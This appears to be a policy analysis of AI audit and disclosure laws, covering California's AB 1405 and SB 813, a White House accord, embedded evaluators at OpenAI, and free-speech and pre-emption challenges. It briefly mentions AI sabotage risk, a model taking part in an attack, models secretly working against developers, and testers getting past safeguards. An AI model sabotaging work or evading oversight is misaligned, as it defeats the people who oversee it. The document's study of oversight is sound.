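The first law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An outside review of whether a developer follows its framework would probably count as such an audit, since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. If so, the non-profits that now do this work would have to register.

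AB 1405 lets clients choose their auditors and lets auditors accept a reasonable fee. Auditors may not examine their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during an audit. Legislators first proposed barring auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law omits this, so an auditor can apply for a job with a client days after giving it a lenient audit.

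The auditor gives the report to the client, and nobody has to publish it. The required contents go beyond Illinois's in one useful way, because the auditor must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access it had. An auditor who had only two days with a folder of documents would have to disclose that. Auditors must also keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years, and the Attorney General could subpoena it.

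An auditor that breaks these rules can lose its registration after a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, and the state can refer the case to the Attorney General. AB 1405 sets no fine of its own. A 2025 version of the bill expressly prohibited auditors from knowingly misrepresenting material facts in a report, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The final law omits this clause but requires objective and impartial judgement. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards are exempt from several of the rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

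The second law creates a kind of official endorsement for auditors. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risk. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the scheme as voluntary. A developer can choose a designated organisation and pay it at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

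These organisations must report yearly to the state on their methods, funding and governance, but they need not report what they found at each company. The agency must consider material misrepresentations in audit reports when it decides whether to suspend or end a designation. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would also have created a state commission to publish standards for auditors to apply.

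SB 813 gives developers one reason to volunteer for an audit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could show the audit to a jury as evidence of care. That makes a favourable audit more valuable, so it also increases the pressure on an auditor that wants to keep its client to produce one.

### The White House accord

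On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

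The outside auditor's job is to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, but not to check what the company tells the public. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the signatories also set no qualifications for the auditor, no test of independence and no duty to publish the results. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common government-appointed auditor and no agreed testing method.

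Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but nothing in the accord would prevent such differences in quality.

| | Who picks and pays | What the public sees | Who answers for a false audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | No penalty for the auditor under the Act |
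| **California AB 1405** | The client | The register of auditors, but no audit reports | The auditor can lose its registration and face referral to the Attorney General |
| **California SB 813** | The client, from a list of designated organisations | Criteria for designation, but no audit reports | The auditor can lose its designation |
| **White House accord** | Not specified; in practice, the company | Nothing required | Nobody |

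### What changed in Gujarat when plants stopped choosing their auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested what would happen if the factories no longer chose their auditors. They worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 233 plants chosen at random followed new rules, while the other 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

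Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors' results were largely fictional, with readings clustered just below the legal limits. For airborne particles, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while repeat measurements found that 59% did. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

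The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters made most of the reductions.

This is strong evidence that private auditors will skew their findings to please a client who can replace them. Auditors in Illinois have the same incentive, and the law there has none of the features the economists introduced. But the economists introduced those features together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

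Repeat measurement would be the easiest to copy. If developers had to keep their logs, an official could pick 200 test answers at random and have someone else rescore them. Paying auditors centrally is also practical, because Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its Act and could collect audit fees the same way.

Random assignment of auditors would be harder for AI than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and plenty of firms that could measure smoke. Only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model. The state could still choose the auditor, even if a lottery among so few made little sense.

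Pollution auditors also had the simpler job of checking whether a plant's emissions exceeded a numerical limit, and a second team could repeat their measurements. The same approach would expose a false 3% figure, but it would not settle whether a developer was right to call a risk low. Gujarat's plants cut their pollution under a regulator that could shut them down, while a developer that faces a $1 million penalty has less to fear from an honest audit.

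### What outside reviewers have seen at AI companies

Several developers have already agreed to let outside reviewers examine their models and reports. In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work or the company's safeguards. METR could read material that Anthropic had removed from the public version. In its published review, METR agreed with the main conclusion that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. Such a review tests the company's reasoning but relies on the company for many of its facts.

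Government testers have instead examined models directly. The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. A month later they published their findings, which included that testers could routinely get around the safeguards they tried. The British institute had been less open in May 2024, when it released results for five models under colour names, so readers could not connect a weakness to a company. The testers did not audit a developer's own test records in either case.

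The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had more access to a company. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another non-profit, initially had two days at OpenAI's offices and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. They disclosed these limits when they published their findings.

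The team also depended on OpenAI for its tools. It used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. If models in that family tend to overlook or excuse a certain kind of behaviour, the investigators could have done the same.

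### Embedded evaluators, as promised and as delivered

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depended on the findings. They also asked evaluators to disclose what access they had and where they disagreed with one another or with the company's staff.

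OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, and Mother Jones reports the limits.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months inside the company, with selected models and training data; OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview and can withhold information |
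| **METR** | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | "Agreed access", for a narrower study than METR had proposed in October |
| **Transluce** | Find gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| **Goodfire** | Analyse models during training to find and fix faults | "Deep access", without a public definition |

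The assessors can see less than an employee can. Safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages (NPR report in Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them. An employee who knows about an unreported test is unlikely to mention it under those terms.

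OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

Goodfire's role looks more like consulting than auditing. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it finds. If it helps fix a model's faults and later assesses the same model, it will be judging its own work. California will forbid registered auditors to do this in the audits that AB 1405 covers.

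OpenAI has promised public reports from the programme. But even if Apollo can publish whatever it wants, it could miss a problem because OpenAI withheld the relevant information on grounds of security or intellectual property. Apollo's report would be much more useful if it listed each request that OpenAI refused.

### Too few auditors and no agreed standard

The same few organisations keep appearing in these reviews, which suggests there are few to choose from. Illinois may need only a handful of competent teams, because few companies count as large frontier developers. Those teams will need a mix of skills because, as Desai points out, technical evaluators understand how models behave, professional auditors know how to test internal controls and evidence, and neither group can do everything. Illinois accepts a firm that hires outside experts on frontier-model safety, so an accounting firm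 could work with one of the non-profits.

The lack of a settled standard is a more serious problem. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing that gives little guidance on how hard a tester should try to draw out a dangerous ability. California asks auditors to use recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

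However, an auditor can compare a published number with a log without a settled science of AI risk, and this kind of check could catch most of the errors in the hypothetical report. Auditors could certify the facts (which tests the developer ran, on which version and with what results) and give any opinion on the risk separately. Readers would then be less likely to mistake a check of the records for a finding that the model is safe.

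An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the developer, because it needs permission to come back and may lose that permission after a harsh report. A legal right of access, such as the one Illinois gives its auditors, reduces this dependence only if the developer can't replace the auditor. The state could appoint auditors for several years at a time and require them to send their unredacted reports directly to the Attorney General.

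Auditors would also be more careful if they faced consequences for bad audits. General consumer law already imposes a few. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, of skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised. TRUSTe settled for $200,000. The agency could bring a similar case against an AI auditor that falsely claimed to have examined logs.

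A specific penalty for auditors would be a stronger deterrent, and it should apply to knowingly or recklessly false statements about what they examined and found. Extending it to honest but mistaken judgements about risk might leave developers with no auditor willing to sign, because so few organisations are qualified.

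## Do free speech, trade secrets or federal law limit these duties?

A developer that does not want to publish can challenge a state's law by claiming that it forces the developer to speak, which the First Amendment limits, or takes its trade secrets without paying for them. Congress could also override the state laws, though it had not done so by December 2026. Federal courts in California have so far mostly let the state require companies to publish facts about their own products and operations. They have been much less willing to let it require opinions about contested subjects, and parts of a risk report look like opinions.

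### How strictly courts judge compelled speech

The First Amendment protects companies as well as people, and it includes a right to stay silent. Courts apply one of three tests to a law that compels speech.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state can make advertisers add "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Some courts also accept other purposes, such as protecting the environment. In 2001 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, used the test on that basis to uphold Vermont's requirement that lamps containing mercury be labeled.

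Other laws on commercial speech face intermediate scrutiny. The state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. If the speech is not commercial, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state must then show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored to it.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned a California law that required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice did not describe the centres' own services and abortion is a controversial subject. It held that the notice probably failed even intermediate scrutiny, but said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual disclosures about commercial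 products.

Six years later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made large social media companies report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. The state defended the law as a transparency measure, but the court held that a company's views on such categories are not commercial speech. It therefore applied strict scrutiny and reversed a ruling that had let California enforce the law.

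### A duty to publish test results

The closest parallels are laws that require companies to disclose drug prices and greenhouse gas emissions. Oregon makes manufacturers report revenue and pricing data for medicines that cost more than $100 a month or have risen steeply in price, according to PYMNTS. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (Koh and Bea, 2025), the Ninth Circuit treated the reports as commercial speech and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, with Judge Bea dissenting in part.

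On 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the same court let California keep requiring large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority's view that these figures "function like product warnings in capital markets". The court held that California probably cannot require a company to report its suppliers' and customers' emissions, which it does not control. These were preliminary rulings on who was likely to win.

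A duty to publish how often a model helped with requests about biological weapons would probably survive a free speech challenge, because that number is a fact about the developer's own product, much as emissions are a fact about a company's operations. A developer could object that most people whom a catastrophe would harm are not its customers, so the law warns the public about a danger rather than informing buyers about a purchase. But greenhouse gases also harm people who own no shares, and the court was satisfied that investors could use the emissions figures. AI investors presumably have a similar interest, since Anthropic's share filing warned of catastrophic risks.

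In defending an AI safety disclosure law, California would have less evidence that disclosure works than it had in *Sanchez*. The judges in that case relied partly on studies in which mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%, and nobody has produced a comparable figure for AI safety reports. The judges also rejected California's argument that the climate disclosure law was needed to prevent misleading speech, because the state had not shown that companies routinely misled people about the climate. Legislators who want an AI disclosure law to last should therefore collect examples of misleading or missing safety reports before they pass it.

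The legal basis could still change. Judge Bennett, who dissented in part in *Sanchez*, would have blocked the emissions rules too. He argued that information does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful (National Law Review, *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, 2026). In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the federal government whether it should hear the Oregon drug case. Morgan takes this as a sign that the justices are considering doing so (*Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, 2026).

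The drug manufacturers want the Supreme Court to decide whether a law should face only intermediate scrutiny because it corrects "information asymmetries" about a product (SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day* (2026)). The main argument for AI transparency laws is that developers know far more about their models than anyone else. If the Court rejected that kind of justification, the case for both SB 53 and Oregon's law would be weaker.

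### A duty to publish an opinion on catastrophic risk

The other law in *Sanchez*, SB 261, required companies to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. The Ninth Circuit held that all of SB 261 is probably unconstitutional. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change should influence their plans. The court regarded these as value-laden judgements on a political subject and applied strict scrutiny. The judges reasoned that California could have encouraged voluntary reports instead.

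A developer could make a similar complaint about SB 53. The state defines catastrophic risk, and people disagree strongly about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Large developers must also explain how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which resembles the duty in *X Corp.* to explain how a company defines hate speech.

California has a good answer to part of this complaint, because SB 53 requires developers to summarise assessments made under their own frameworks, so they do not have to adopt the state's view of the danger. Whether a model helps a novice grow a virus is also a technical question, even if the answer is uncertain. The state's position is weaker if a law makes developers say how much risk is acceptable, because testing cannot determine that.

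Legislators could avoid most of the problem by requiring facts about each assessment: which tests the developer ran, what they found, who reviewed them and what the company decided. A developer that adds "we judge the risk low" would then be speaking by choice. They should also draft the factual duties so that these can operate on their own. California's emissions law, SB 253, provides that its other provisions remain in force if a court strikes one down, but the Ninth Circuit still asked the lower court to decide whether the valid parts can survive without the invalid one.

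### A duty not to mislead

The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so this duty is easiest to defend when a developer is promoting a product. Commercial speech can include more than advertisements. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court allowed a claim over statements Nike had made in press releases and letters about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case, then dismissed it without a ruling. *Kasky* helps Attorney General Bonta, who is suing OpenAI over assurances about how it tests its models.

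SB 53's ban also covers opinion articles and testimony to legislators, which courts are more likely to treat as political speech. Political speech can be protected even when it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. The good-faith exception makes SB 53 easier to defend here, because the state cannot punish a chief executive for an honest and reasonable mistake in a public debate.

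### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The first appeal over an AI transparency law in California concerns AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must address twelve topics, such as where the data came from and whether they include copyrighted material. xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, claiming that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague to follow. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

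Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. In extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasoned that the summaries are commercial speech because they help people choose between models. He was tempted to apply *Zauderer*, but chose intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would win on free speech. Further evidence might show that such general summaries do little for consumers.

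On vagueness, Judge Bernal accepted that "high-level summary" is not very clear by itself, but found that the list of topics made it clear enough for now. A safety law that lists the specific facts developers must disclose would therefore be easier to defend against a vagueness claim, and easier to enforce.

xAI appealed. Harrow and Rashkovich (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology*, compare the summaries to an ingredient label and ask the Ninth Circuit to apply *Zauderer*. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also supports a relaxed test for accurate information about commercial products (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)). At the hearing on 18 November the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited the drug-price and climate rulings, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge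 To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

SB 53's safety disclosures are in some ways easier to defend in court than AB 2013's training-data summaries. Preventing mass deaths is a stronger reason for a law than helping consumers compare products, and SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, while AB 2013 has no such exception. But AB 2013 requires only facts, so a victory for California in defending it would not settle whether the state can compel a developer to explain its judgements about risk.

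Some duties do not require publication, such as the duty to send California confidential summaries about models in internal use. PPC Land reports that Judge Bernal distinguished reports to a government from disclosures made directly to the public, and noted that public disclosures generally face strict scrutiny unless they are commercial speech. Confidential reports may therefore be easier to defend, but sending information to the state is not a complete defense, because the reports in *X Corp.* also went to the Attorney General.

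xAI's suit does not challenge SB 53. The company published a frontier AI framework on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued and two days before SB 53 took effect, according to a list of authorities in Harrow and Rashkovich's brief. That does not prevent xAI or another developer from challenging SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act later. The Ninth Circuit's rulings would not bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois, which belong to other circuits.

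### Are safety results trade secrets?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses data it promised to keep confidential. A company that submits data knowing the government may publish it has a much weaker claim.

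The Court added in a footnote that a company does not lose a trade secret when published data reveal its product's harmful side effects and sales fall. Sales fall because customers know more about the product, not because the company has lost an advantage over its competitors. On this reasoning, a developer could not call a safety result a trade secret merely because it is embarrassing. For example, learning that a company's model helped with 30 of 100 dangerous requests would not enable a rival to build a better model.

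A developer has a stronger trade-secret claim to the methods behind a test result than to the result itself. These methods include software that draws out a model's hidden abilities and techniques for training safeguards. In 2002 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, blocked a Massachusetts law that could have made public the ingredients of each cigarette brand. Training data are more like a list of ingredients than test results are.

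xAI's property claim failed at the first stage because it was too general. The company did not allege that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty. However, OpenAI's summary was so broad that it revealed little, which weakens this evidence.

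The Oregon drug case could affect property claims too. The Ninth Circuit rejected the manufacturers' claim, and they have asked the Supreme Court whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever expect the law to protect their trade secrets from disclosure. xAI (2026) filed a brief in that case, saying that the ruling harms it even though it is not a drug company. AI developers have a better argument than drug manufacturers, because until recently hardly any law regulated how they built their models. That argument is weaker for models released after SB 53 took effect.

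### Dangerous details

Some details of a safety evaluation, such as the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards, should stay private because they would help attackers, even if they have no commercial value. Publishing test questions also spoils the test, because later models may learn the answers in training.

Publishing even a bare score carries some risk, because a malicious user could use it to choose which model to try. But such a user can usually find this out by testing the models, while a customer or legislator rarely has the time or skill to do so. On balance, it is therefore better to publish the scores.

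Biologists faced this problem in December 2011, when a US advisory board asked two journals to omit the methods from papers on how bird flu could spread between mammals. The board reversed its advice the following March, after the scientists revised the papers. One difficulty was that nobody had a practical way to share the full versions with only the researchers who needed them. AI developers have an easier task because a regulator or an auditor can hold the complete report.

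### What redaction solves, and what it can hide

A redaction with a stated reason protects the secret and shows readers that something is missing. Allowing such redactions also makes the law easier to defend in court, because the state demands no more than it needs. SB 53 gives developers this option, but it also lets them shorten the explanation if a full one would reveal too much.

The hypothetical developer could misuse this by publishing the three exercises in which the model gave novices no meaningful help and removing the fourth "to protect public safety". That reason would sound plausible because the exercise did concern biological weapons. But readers would draw the wrong conclusion, and no official routinely reads the unredacted original. The ban on misleading statements should cover the remaining text, but the Attorney General would first need a reason to suspect that it was misleading.

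Three rules would make this harder:

- A developer could never redact the existence of a test, the number of attempts or the overall result, unless a regulator agreed.
- The developer would list each redaction separately with its legal ground, much as a party to a lawsuit must list the documents it withholds as privileged.
- An official would compare a random sample of redactions with the original text and could order the developer to restore what it had no good reason to remove.

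The exception in the first rule matters because a result can occasionally be dangerous by itself, for example if it reveals that an unexpected method works.

### What the federal government has done

Congress can override state law, but the President cannot do so by executive order alone. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, instead directed the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

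The Justice Department's best-known case under this policy was against Colorado's AI Act, which xAI had challenged in April 2026. Colorado replaced the Act with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled. The episode shows that a lawsuit can influence a legislature before a court rules, but not that the department's legal arguments are sound.

In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no power to displace state law. Even if the agency has that power, SB 53's ban on misleading statements would be unlikely to conflict with federal law, because the FTC Act also forbids deception.

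| Federal measure | Effect on state law | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Executive Order 14365** (December 2025) | Directs lawsuits and withholds some broadband money | No court ruling on its theory of pre-emption |
| **FTC policy statement** (July 2026) | Claims that federal law overrides conflicting state AI laws | Proposed |
| **Great American Artificial Intelligence Act** (June 2026) | Freezes state laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft |
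| **FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925** (July 2026) | As introduced, bars new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it to spare stricter state laws |

### The bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. It would require large frontier developers to publish a framework and to disclose, before releasing a model, which risks they assessed and what they found. Licensed auditors would check compliance every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The audits would be twice as frequent as Illinois's and give auditors much more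 access.

In exchange, states would lose power over how companies build models. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office said AB 2013 would be preempted and the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The audits and transparency duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

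The two representatives introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on 23 July. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a rewrite that would set a federal minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. The new version would also require developers to disclose any use of AI to build further models largely without people, known as recursive self-improvement, and to submit to audits of it. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

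A federal law that set only minimum standards would leave courts to decide whether it or a state's law is more protective. New York requires a more detailed framework than Illinois but, unlike Illinois, doesn't require an audit. A court could compare each state's law with the federal law as a whole or duty by duty, and the two methods could lead to different answers.

The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A federal transparency law will therefore need Republican support.

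### One national rule or several

The White House and much of the industry argue that differing state rules slow innovation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out.

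These figures cover all kinds of AI law, so they are weak evidence about safety reports. The three frontier laws are so similar that a developer can use most of the same documents for all of them. A national rule would help more with audits, because few organisations can do them and each state could otherwise set its own standard. Federal testers can also work with classified information about weapons, which state officials rarely see.

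Defenders of state laws answer that Congress has had years to pass a comparable law and hasn't. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, and 36 state attorneys general have opposed broad pre-emption, according to Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États* (2026). States can also amend their laws faster than Congress can as the technology changes. If Congress replaced state laws with a weak federal one, developers would have fewer duties and perhaps only one enforcer, whose priorities could change after an election.

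Congress could set a single federal standard and let states help enforce it. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 overrides inconsistent state rules but lets both the FTC and state attorneys general enforce the federal law. A transparency law built the same way would give developers a single set of documents to publish, and a state could sue a developer if federal officials did nothing.
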